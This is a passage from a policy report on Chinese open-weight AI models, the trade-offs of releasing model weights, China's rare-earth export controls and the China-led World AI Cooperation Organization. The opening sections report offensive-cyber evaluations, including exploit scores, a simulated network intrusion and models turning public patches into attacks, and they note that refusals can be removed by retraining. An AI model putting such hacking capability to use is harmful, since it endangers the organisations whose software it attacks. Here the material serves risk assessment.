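K3 was also much less capable than the best American models. On a test based on 41 real flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, it scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the most serious level of attack, in which the attacker can run any program on the target machine, but the American models reached it on about half the flaws.

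The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished all 32 in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and raised no alarms, so the result applies to small, badly protected organisations. Even so, one success in ten is useful to an attacker who can run the model repeatedly against many targets.

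The joint assessment dates from July, before Moonshot released the much stronger K3.1 Pro. In October Epoch AI reported that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly US$1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. A software maker facing such models has to shorten the time between writing a fix and delivering it.

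Z.AI recognised that GLM-5.3 was dangerous. In August it delayed publishing the weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Better refusals may put off casual users, but they do little to stop anyone who can retrain the model. Moonshot's method of removing material before training is harder to undo, because a user has to gather the missing examples and pay for the extra training. But it works less well, as the score of 81% shows, because much of the skill comes from learning to program.

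### Whom withholding delays

Keeping weights private is supposed to delay dangerous uses. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, July 2026) examines who has to wait. It models a developer with an AI system useful for both attack and defence. The developer can keep the system on its own servers, give it to chosen defenders before publishing it, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with almost no restrictions.

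Commey distinguishes sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised criminals, from opportunists who attack only when it is easy. The defenders are the many organisations and software maintainers protecting themselves. If the developer withholds the weights, sophisticated attackers and defenders can still find an equally good substitute through theft, distillation, an intermediary or another company's release.

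He assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. His baseline values of λ are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, an average wait of about 1.05 years, and 0.70 for defenders, about 1.43 years. After *t* years, the probability that a group still has no substitute is e<sup>−λt</sup>. If everyone would find the model equally useful, that probability is also how much publication adds for the group at that date.

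After one year, publishing the weights would have added 39% (e<sup>−0.95</sup>) of the model's full usefulness for sophisticated attackers and 50% (e<sup>−0.70</sup>) for defenders, so withholding them has delayed defenders more. Publication adds nearly 100% for opportunists, who have almost no other way to get the capability.

Commey proves that withholding gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. He does not conclude that developers should publish, because extra attacks by opportunists or irreversible harm may outweigh the benefit to defenders. He compared the four policies across thousands of combinations of 13 inputs. Each policy was best for some combinations, but how often depended heavily on the range of values he allowed. His method is therefore more useful for listing the quantities to estimate before a release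 than for choosing a policy.

The same assumptions can be used to calculate the chance that early access works, meaning that defenders have their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before publication. If defenders need three months on average, then at Commey's baseline rate for attackers, a six-month head start succeeds about 74% of the time. A two-week head start, the length of Z.AI's delay, succeeds about 14% of the time.

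Two of Commey's assumptions fit the Chinese releases badly. He treats the groups' searches as independent, but a Chinese company that publishes a model gives everyone the same substitute on the same day, so American withholding delays everyone by roughly the lag, which is four to seven months for hacking skills by the estimates above. His baseline also assumes that everyone can use a published model immediately, but a hospital can't easily run 1.56 terabytes of weights, while a state intelligence service can. He notes this problem for K3 and works out a version of his model that includes delays.

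When a developer withholds a model, smuggled chips, distillation and theft all help a state find substitutes faster, but they do much less for defenders such as hospitals. The more a state gains in these ways, the larger its advantage over defenders. That strengthens the case for publishing models, although publication would still make attacks easier for opportunists.

### The case for open models

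UK AISI warns about the risks of open-weight models but also lists their benefits. An organisation can run one without sending its data to anyone and adapt it to its own work, and no company can change or withdraw the model later. The June 2026 order that made Anthropic switch off Fable gave foreign customers a strong reason to value that protection. Some kinds of safety research require access to weights, and scientists can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model.

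Open models can help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Moonshot makes a similar argument about teams that maintain old software, which rarely gets a security review.

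Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks Delangue overstates the benefit. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. They disagree mainly about how fast defenders can act, which Commey's calculation also depends on. A large technology company with its own security staff will probably gain from an open model, but a small organisation with old software and nobody to update it will probably lose unless its suppliers use the same models to fix the software first.

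The case for publishing a model's weights is strongest when the model is well behind the best and has modest hacking and biological capabilities. Most Qwen downloads are of such models. They are useful to students and small businesses but add almost nothing to what a state can already do.

### The American response

American governments began by restricting their own use of Chinese models. In early 2025 Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from government devices, and the US Navy told its personnel not to use it. Congress later ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. These rules suit an app that sends data to China, but they are harder to apply to open weights, because a supplier may build its product on one of more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives without saying so. A derivative that runs on an American server sends nothing to China, though it may keep some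 of the original model's behavior, such as censorship. CAISI found K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

The US government also wants American alternatives, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for leading open models from the United States. OpenAI published GPT-OSS the next month, and Nvidia, which sells more chips when more people run models, publishes the Nemotron models. On 1 December 2026 Amazon released the weights of Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model so far. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was still about three months behind K3.1 Pro, so companies that want the best free model have to use a Chinese one.

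The government has done less about the risks. Its voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models covers some closed models but leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web. American officials could test K3, as CAISI did, but they could not stop Moonshot from publishing it. Restricting American closed models more tightly does not solve this problem either. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* notes that by the summer, GLM-5.2 was doing well against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in some security tests at half the cost.

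### Prices, the lead and the cost of waiting

The price gap between Chinese and American models is largest for simple work. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs US$0.28 per million output tokens, while Claude Opus 4.8 costs US$25, about 89 times as much. The gap is much smaller near the top of the rankings. K3.1 Pro costs US$2 per million input tokens and US$10 per million output tokens, half the price of Opus 5.5 and the same as GPT-6.1 Sol.

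Moonshot's prices have risen as its models have caught up. K2.5 cost US$1.20 per million tokens and K3.1 Pro costs US$4, using Artificial Analysis' mix of three input tokens to one output token. K3.1 Pro also writes long answers, and it used 150 million tokens to complete the company's tests, against a typical 87 million, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A customer who compares only the price per token will therefore overestimate the saving.

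Lambert expects open models to take over repetitive business tasks, leaving the leading developers with the harder and better-paid work. Losing the cheap end of the market would hurt them less than losing customers who pay for the best model. It's hard to say how much Chinese competition has lowered American prices, because running a model of a given quality gets cheaper every year and American companies undercut one another.

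Publishing K3's weights shortens the leading developers' lead over others who can run the model to about the length of their lead over China. It does not by itself bring China closer to those developers, and it even helps them, since they can read Moonshot's technical report and copy its methods. If K3 did learn from Claude, as the American security agencies say, the release also passed some of Claude's skills to anyone with the hardware to run it.

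The short lead also makes it costly to delay a release for safety testing. Claude Fable 5.1 came out 64 days before Moonshot published an equally strong model. If Anthropic had spent nine more weeks on safety tests, it would have started selling Fable 5.1 at about the time a free equivalent appeared. Customers would have had less reason to pay for it, and the delay would have kept the capability from the public for only those nine weeks.

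That calculation holds only if Moonshot would have kept to its timetable. A Chinese developer that trains its models on American models' answers can't start until those models are on sale, so a later American release might delay the Chinese one too. Moonshot's rule on hacking has a similar effect, because it ties what the company will publish to what closed models already on sale can do. Anthropic still does not offer Mythos 5 to the general public. For a model whose main danger is its hacking skills, a six-month gap gives defenders time to make some of the most urgent repairs.

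## Withholding minerals: China's rare-earth controls of October 2025

China refines most of the world's rare earths and gallium, which American chip companies need, and since 2023 it has restricted exports of them in steps. The widest rules, announced on 9 October 2025, covered goods made in other countries and singled out advanced chips and some AI research for review. China suspended them a month later as part of a trade deal, and has extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Such controls help China only if they slow down American companies or persuade Washington to release chips, because withholding minerals does not itself provide computing power.

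### What the metals do

Rare earths are 17 metals that are hard to separate from one another because their chemistry is so similar. A little dysprosium or terbium helps a neodymium magnet stay strong when it gets hot. Motors with these magnets position silicon wafers inside chipmaking machines, and cooling fans and hard drives use weaker ones. Chipmakers also use some rare earths in sputtering targets, blocks of material that a machine bombards to knock off atoms, which coat the wafer in a thin film. Yttrium coatings protect the inside of the machines that etch patterns into silicon.

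Gallium and germanium are not rare earths. Manufacturers use gallium compounds in efficient power chips and in lasers that carry data between servers. Germanium goes into optical fibre and some very fast transistors.

China mines most of the world's rare earths and refines over 90% of them, according to the Global Rift blog post *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The US Geological Survey puts China's share of newly produced gallium at about 98% and of refined germanium at about 60%. Refining matters more than mining because magnet factories cannot use ore from California or Australia until its metals are separated, and few plants outside China can separate dysprosium and terbium.

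### From licences to a ban

In July 2023 China announced that exporters would need licences to ship gallium and germanium from 1 August. The announcement came nine months after the American chip controls and just after the Netherlands published its own limits on chipmaking machines. Chinese customs recorded almost no exports of either metal in August, and trade resumed afterwards as officials issued licences.

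On 3 December 2024, a day after Washington restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, China stopped permitting exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard industrial materials to the United States, and tightened checks on graphite (王, 2026, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items*). The announcement also made people in any country legally liable for passing these Chinese goods on to American buyers. The trade continued, and in 2025 Reuters found that American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico had jumped.

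In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them, for all buyers. Its magnet exports in May were about three quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week. Exporters did not need a licence for electronic components or products made by further processing the magnets in China, according to *China Suspends Export Controls*, a summary by the law firm Pillsbury. The rules therefore favoured companies that bought finished parts from Chinese factories over those that bought magnets to make the parts themselves.

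### The October rules

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issued several announcements on 9 October 2025. Some added five more rare earths to the licensing list, along with equipment and technology for processing them. The most unusual, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), required foreign companies to get Beijing's permission before sending certain goods from one foreign country to another.

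The notice applied to magnets containing samarium, dysprosium or terbium, to parts and modules containing such magnets, and to several kinds of sputtering target. A foreign company needed a permit in any of these cases:

- The item was made abroad, and Chinese rare earths on the ministry's list made up at least 0.1% of its value.
- The item was made abroad with Chinese technology for mining, refining or recycling rare earths or for making magnets.
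- The item came from China in the first place.

The law firm summary *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (Jones Day, 2025) compares these provisions to two American rules. One covers foreign goods with enough American content, and the other covers foreign goods made with American technology. The first normally applies once American content reaches 10% or 25% of an item's value, depending on the destination, so China's threshold was at least a hundred times lower.

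Even a 0.1% threshold is hard for an expensive machine to reach. Speedmatrix paid about US$3.2 million for each Nvidia rack, so a rack would need to contain US$3,200 worth of the listed Chinese metals. If dysprosium cost US$500 a kilogram, that would be more than six kilograms, far more than the fans and pumps in a rack are likely to contain. A US$200 motor would need only 20 cents' worth. The controls would therefore have covered few finished servers but many of their parts, as well as the replacement parts for chipmaking machines.

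The ministry said it would normally refuse permits for military users and for anything that could improve military capabilities. It would also refuse companies on its control lists and their subsidiaries. It would decide case by case on goods for developing or making three things:

- processor chips at 14 nanometres or smaller, which covers every leading AI chip
- memory chips with 256 or more layers
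- the equipment and materials for making either

The same case-by-case review applied to research on AI "with potential military uses". Almost any capable model has such uses, so officials could have applied this clause very widely. But it covered shipments of listed goods, not models or software, so it would have affected Anthropic or OpenAI only through their suppliers.

The permit system relied on each seller giving the next buyer a declaration that stated the Chinese rare-earth content and the duty to apply to Beijing for a permit. China has no inspectors in Dutch or Taiwanese factories, so it would have had to enforce the rule mainly by threatening to cut off companies that ignored it. SMM's *The scope of rare earth items subject to this round of controls* quotes the ministry defending the controls as "an internationally common practice".

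The provision on goods of Chinese origin took effect immediately. The two on goods made abroad were due to start on 1 December 2025 but have not taken effect.

### A truce in short extensions

Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff the day after the announcement. He met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October, and their governments struck a deal, which the White House described in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). China agreed to suspend the October rules, buy American soybeans and end its investigations of American chip companies. The United States agreed to cut some tariffs and to suspend its Affiliates Rule for a year. The rule, published on 30 September, automatically extended American trade restrictions on blacklisted companies to any company they owned at least half of.

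The White House also said China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, which it called "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". This was an overstatement because, according to Global Rift, the April 2025 licensing system, which covers dysprosium and terbium, is still in force. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) adds that the 2024 ban on sales to American military users stayed in force throughout.

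The suspensions were due to end in November 2026. Trump had secured only a short extension at a September summit in Washington, according to CNA's *Five takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi in Washington* (2026). On 9 November China extended the pause on its October 2025 rules until 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The same day, the United States extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule until 10 January as well (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). On 24 November China extended the pause on its gallium, germanium and antimony ban until 27 January.

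Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November without settling their disputes over AI chips and export controls, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

### Did the metals win chips?

Many accounts credit the mineral controls with loosening American limits on Nvidia's chips. The order of events makes that plausible.

| When | Minerals and talks | American decisions on chips |
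|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | China requires licences for seven rare earths | The government restricts Nvidia's H20 |
| May and June 2025 | Magnets run short; the two sides meet in Geneva and London | The government halts sales of chip-design software to China |
| July 2025 | Magnet shipments recover | The government allows design software again and promises H20 licences |
| October and November 2025 | China announces the October rules, then suspends them | The government suspends the Affiliates Rule |
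| December 2025 and January 2026 | The truce holds | Trump allows H200 sales, and the bureau begins case-by-case review |
| November 2026 | Both sides extend their suspensions to 10 January | The bureau restricts rented chips abroad |

The link is well documented for chip-design software. The American government restricted the software in response to China's rare-earth controls, according to CSIS's *London Calling*, and lifted the restriction after the London talks. A Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore describes the truce as lower tariffs and looser export controls in exchange for magnets.

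The Affiliates Rule is nearly as clear a case. The White House listed its suspension among the American actions in the deal, and *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes it as given in return for China's delay of the October controls. The bureau's notice, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), does not mention China's side of the bargain. It estimates that the suspension would avoid only 245 licence applications in a year, though that number leaves out sales that companies would have abandoned.

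American officials disagreed about whether H20 sales were part of a deal for magnets. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Reuters in July 2025 that "we put that in the trade deal with the magnets", according to Malay Mail (2025). He repeated the claim on CNBC, as NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025) reported. Two weeks later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "there's nothing that's being exchanged for anything". Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that export controls had not come up in two days of talks in Stockholm, according to International Trade Today's *Another 90-Day Truce for China as Yet Undecided* (2025). His statement does not rule out a bargain in London in June, but Barchart's *US and China Edge Toward AI Tech Truce in London Talks*, a market summary, reported that the American offer there left the H20 restricted. Jensen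 Huang had also met Trump days before the reversal. Lutnick's account is good evidence that magnets were part of the reason for the reversal, but not that they were the main one.

The link between the rare-earth controls and the H200 sales is only an inference. Trump announced the sales about six weeks after the deal in South Korea, but the White House's list of the deal's terms doesn't mention any Nvidia chip. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) mentions both the summit and months of lobbying by Huang, and the arrangement included a 25% tariff that raises money for the US government. Any of these could explain the decision.

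The H200 matters most to the argument because the other three concessions only undid restrictions that Washington had introduced in 2025. China regained design software and the H20, which it could buy before that April, and escaped a six-week-old rule. The H200 was the only chip on the list that American rules had kept from China since the original controls. The documented bargains therefore show that withholding minerals can get a new restriction reversed, but the case that it gained China access to something better is much weaker.

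Events in November 2026 also count against a strong version of the claim. The rule on rented chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and four days later Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex. China still extended its pause on the gallium ban the next day. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the new chip curbs will test the truce, so Beijing may be waiting for January. So far, it has withheld no metal in response, even though Washington closed a route that Moonshot considered worth months of progress.

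### The chips Beijing turned away

China's government has also discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips that Washington allowed. Soon after the H20's return in July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and officials urged companies to avoid it. Nvidia sold only about US$50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended that October.

The H200 followed a similar course. In July 2026, six months after the bureau began case-by-case review, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, three people told The Information (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*), so the delay did not come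 from a lack of American effort.

ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200 deliveries in August, under import licences that China grants case by case, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, and roughly 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

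An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so 600,000 H200s would have more than seven times the estimated computing capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus. They would need about 780 megawatts if each used 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power. This helps explain why *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, an article in Tom's Hardware, says Hong Kong cannot power them.

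The figure of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong may be too high. Speedmatrix paid about US$30,000 for each H200, including its server, and at that price 600,000 would cost about US$18 billion. Nvidia reported US$2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter to 25 October, and Kessler's testimony suggests that few chips arrived before then. But Nvidia may not yet have counted the stored chips as sales. On 17 November Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping them and had no plans to resume.

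Beijing is probably refusing these chips to guarantee a market for Huawei and reduce dependence on American technology, which suggests that getting them was not the main purpose of its mineral threats. It appears to share Huang's view that sales keep Chinese developers reliant on Nvidia, and limits sales for that reason. This policy leaves Chinese developers short of chips now, since Huawei cannot meet their demand. The shortage was bearable while they could rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia. The November rule makes it worse, so Beijing may become more willing to let the chips in.

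### What the leading developers could lose

Higher metal prices would hardly matter to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. If a US$3.2 million rack contained 100 grams of dysprosium at US$500 a kilogram, a tenfold price rise would add US$450, about 0.014% of the rack's cost.

A missing part would matter much more. At the November rental price of US$7.19 an hour each, 100,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips earn more than US$500 million a month, so a data centre of that size that opens a month late for lack of pumps or fans loses far more than the metal is worth. Shortages in chip factories would take longer to affect developers, perhaps a year or more, because a late etching machine reduces wafer output first and the supply of finished chips only later. Chinese customers of the same factories would also get fewer chips. No leading developer is publicly known to have delayed a data centre because of China's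 mineral controls.

The bargaining has already affected developers, who can plan for a rival that is short of chips but can't control whether a trade official offers that rival chips in return for magnets. In July 2025 Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, an advisory firm in Washington, told Reuters that a million H20s could let China significantly narrow the American lead or even overtake the United States. It is doubtful that China could overtake the United States this way, because the H20 has only about 15% of the H100's processing speed. A million would add about 150,000 H100-equivalents, less than twice Horinger's capacity, although the H20 does better at inference than this measure suggests.

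Developers have interests on both sides of such a bargain. Anthropic wants strict chip controls to protect its lead, but they make China more likely to hold back parts for the data centres it is building. Analysts in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) think Trump gained little from his three summits with Xi that year.

### How long the lever lasts

Each use of the controls gives customers a reason to find other suppliers. After China cut rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan invested in Australian mining and over the following years reduced China's share of its supply from about 90% to about 60%. In 2025 the Australian company Lynas began producing dysprosium in Malaysia, and the Pentagon guaranteed a minimum price to MP Materials, which mines in California. Magnet makers have also learned to use less dysprosium. Aluminium and zinc refineries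 outside China can recover gallium and germanium if the price is high enough to pay for the equipment.

Japan's experience also shows how slow this is, since it still bought most of its rare earths from China more than ten years later. Stockpiles can cover part of the gap. In February 2026 Trump announced a US$12 billion reserve of critical minerals, and each extension of the truce gives companies two more months to build their own stocks. Stockpiled metal is less useful than finished magnets, though, because much of the magnet-making is also in China.

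Chinese exporters lose money when the controls reduce exports. *China's Ministry of Commerce announces enhanced export controls on rare earths*, an analysis by the minerals research company Project Blue, forecast that the October rules would raise prices abroad and lower them in China, as the April licences had. Chinese mines and refineries would then sell less, at lower prices, while high foreign prices would help fund their new competitors.

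Washington can also retaliate, as it did in May 2025 by restricting exports of jet engines, ethane and chip-design software. Chinese chip designers depend on that software, so retaliation against a long mineral embargo could slow development of the domestic chips Beijing is trying to protect. Threatening an embargo and then suspending it harms China much less than carrying it out. But the threat will weaken as refineries open elsewhere, and Chinese factories will probably still be short of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, so China's best chance to trade metals for chips is in the next two or three years.

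## Writing international rules: the World AI Cooperation Organization and technical standards

China's hold over metals will weaken as refineries open in other countries. Influence over international rules may last longer, and a state can gain it without ore or chips. In July 2025 China proposed an intergovernmental body for AI, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and a year later 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. China, Russia and Iran, all compute-denied states, have now signed, but the United States has not. As of early November 2026, the agreement was not in force and WAICO had made no rules.

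### From a proposal to 38 signatures

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, in the same month that China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan, a programme for international cooperation on AI. He warned delegates, many of them from developing countries, of an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Preparations took another year. President Xi Jinping promoted the proposed organization at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea on 1 November 2025. In June 2026 officials in Beijing were still inviting other states to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

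Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for China on 16 July 2026. Ministers or senior officials from Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia also signed, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African countries. Representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended that week's conference, so most of those represented did not sign.

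Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica also signed at the end of July. By November there were 38 founding members. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, ratified the agreement on 6 November. China was the first member to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so it then needed two more.

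Since the signing, WAICO has gained nine members and one ratification. China's foreign ministry says the organization is still being set up and will focus on practical cooperation with poorer countries.

### Powers and money

The best account of the agreement is by Magliveras (2026), who teaches international law at the University of the Aegean. Article 2 sets four purposes: making AI available to all, creating an open and non-discriminatory environment for developing it, narrowing the gap between countries, and working together on risks. Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI, so any rules it writes would not cover military systems, including those Chinese researchers have built with the help of American models.

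Under Article 3, WAICO will also match members that need AI products with members that supply them, train people, encourage open-source development, and "align and coordinate" national strategies, rules and technical standards. Magliveras thinks it could eventually produce binding principles without a new treaty. That is possible, but the functions he lists all involve help or coordination, and none lets WAICO give orders to a member, let alone a company.

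WAICO's two organs are a Council of all its members and a Secretariat. The Council decides by consensus where it can, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. At least two thirds of all members must attend for a meeting to be valid.

| Members | Members needed for a valid meeting | Yes votes needed if only that many attend | Yes votes needed if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
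| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras gives slightly lower figures, 13 votes for an organization of 29 and one vote for an organization of three. But two thirds of 20 is 13.3, so 13 votes would fall short, and one vote out of two would be enough only if the other member abstained. His broader worry is sound, because in an organization of 38, 18 countries, fewer than half, could pass a decision at a thinly attended meeting. In an organization of three, two countries could make all the decisions.

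The same voting rules limit China, which has one vote, as Togo does. At a full meeting of 38 members, 13 no votes can stop any proposal, and WAICO has at least 13 African members, enough to block one together. China's advantages come before the vote, because it proposed the organization, hosts its headquarters and will probably pay a large part of the costs.

The Council will set annual contributions using the system of the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency, which sorts its members into ten classes, plus an extra one for the least developed. WAICO can also take money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and earn income from projects. The Council must approve each outside contribution, and no contribution may distort WAICO's purposes. Under these terms, a Chinese AI company or Google could in principle pay for work on standards if the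 Council agreed.

A member that dislikes the result can leave by giving at least a year's notice. Any country can apply to join, but the Council approves applications, so the founding members would decide whether to admit the United States if it applied.

### How a standard comes to bind a company

RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a regional communications body of post-Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards first among WAICO's functions. A technical standard is a written specification of how to build, test or describe a product. Companies can ignore a standard until someone who controls a sale requires it.

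If WAICO published a test for chatbots that give medical advice, a health ministry could buy only products that had passed. A regulator could go further and require private hospitals to use only chatbots certified by an approved laboratory. A trade agreement could then oblige several countries to accept one another's certificates. In each case, WAICO would only write the test, and national governments would give it force.

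The July conference moved in this direction. Its outcome document, reproduced in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), calls for faster work on security, industrial and ethical standards and for countries to recognise each other's standards. It also suggests that they consider international trade rules for AI. If testing a product cost US$100,000 per country, an invented figure, selling in all 38 members would require US$3.8 million in tests without mutual recognition and US$100,000 with it. Small companies would benefit most, since large ones such as Google can afford 38 tests. Companies whose home laboratories take part from the start would benefit first, and an American laboratory would need the members to accept it.

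The content of a standard could matter more than the cost of the tests. For example, a hypothetical clause requiring that buyers be able to run a model on their own computers would favour open-weight models without banning closed ones. Moonshot could easily meet it, but Anthropic would have to give customers the weights of Claude. The clause could look like an ordinary data-protection measure and would not have to mention any company or country.

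Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at the Slovak think tank CEIAS, argues that Chinese norms may spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents. Her argument appears in CEIAS's collection of expert views, *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026). More and more users are building on free Chinese models, and a ministry that does so for its services adopts the developer's choices about which requests to refuse and how to handle politically sensitive subjects, without any Council vote.

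In the same collection, Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, an organisation that campaigns for free expression, instead stresses people, arguing that institutions shape what others accept as good practice by bringing governments together and training their officials. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports in *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) that Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years. If all the places went to the other 37 members, each would receive about 27 a year. That is far too few to build an AI industry, but a small country may have fewer than 27 officials working on AI policy.

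### Why rules suit a state short of chips

The United States has far more AI compute than China, but compute doesn't affect voting power in WAICO or the UN General Assembly. WAICO's 38 members make up about a fifth of the UN's 193 member states. Blablová thinks WAICO may help China more by giving it a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN than by shaping principles directly.

Some of those positions match the interests of a country under export controls. In his speech at the conference, Xi called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, the usual Chinese complaint about American chip restrictions. The chair's statement includes a call for stable AI supply chains and fair participation by companies from all countries. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a summary of a Chinese commentary, directly contrasts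 WAICO and open-source development with American export controls.

These principles could also embarrass China. Its rare-earth rules of October 2025, which extended to factories in other countries, set a poor example on stable supply chains, and China justified them on national security grounds. A member that depends on Chinese magnets could cite Xi's speech against such rules.

The statement is more cautious about open source than Chinese publicity suggests. It calls open source a vital path to inclusive development, but it also asks countries to "respect the independent choices of enterprises" and to share research on the basis of sound protection for intellectual property. Alibaba could therefore keep the weights of Qwen4-Max private, and OpenAI those of its own models, without departing from the statement. Shanghai's report of the event went further, saying that China would provide "open-source,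 high-performance large models to the world" (Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026)).

The agreement, as Magliveras describes it, has no clause that would give China American chips. It promotes access to "AI technologies and services", but the United States, which controls the sale of the best chips, has not signed it. The chip shortage also limits what China can offer its partners. It can give away model weights at almost no cost, but the partners need hardware to run them, and Huawei has no AI chips to spare. WAICO members that want serious computing power of their own will mostly have to turn to Nvidia. Indonesia and Brazil, both founding members, have needed an American licence for Nvidia's advanced chips since November. That gives the two governments a reason to support Chinese complaints about export controls, but also a reason not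 to annoy Washington.

### The United Nations

WAICO's functions include promoting the UN's own work on AI governance, and the chair's statement gives the UN the central role. In September 2024 the General Assembly approved the Pact for the Future, which includes an annex on digital cooperation, the Global Digital Compact. In August 2025 the Assembly set the terms for a new independent scientific panel on AI and a new forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Global Dialogue held its first session in July 2026, the same month China launched WAICO.

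Magliveras points out that none of this can produce binding law, and that no one at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. The Shanghai statement urges countries to keep implementing a 2024 General Assembly resolution on international cooperation to build AI capacity. The resolution concerns help for countries that lack skills and equipment, so it places no obligation on companies that develop advanced models.

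China could still use the two tracks together. Magliveras asks whether the UN could leave WAICO out of the Global Dialogue if WAICO had already written its own rules, and whether a panel drafting a legal text could avoid building on them. A group of 38 countries with a finished draft would have an advantage over 155 that have none, but WAICO has not produced a draft so far.

According to Caster, China prefers UN processes run by states to those that also include companies and civil groups, such as the Internet Governance Forum. In a meeting of governments, Anthropic and OpenAI can speak only through the United States, so their influence depends on how much Washington cares about the meeting. The United States has relied mainly on measures it can enforce alone, above all export controls. This approach works well for chips, which remain subject to American law worldwide, but it gives the United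 States little say over a standard that Indonesia or Kenya adopts for its own hospitals.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing in Shanghai and called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier initiative of Xi's, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he told the conference. Xinhua is a Chinese state agency and had a strong incentive to quote his friendliest remarks, but his presence gave the new body some standing.

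### Which rules have bound the leading developers

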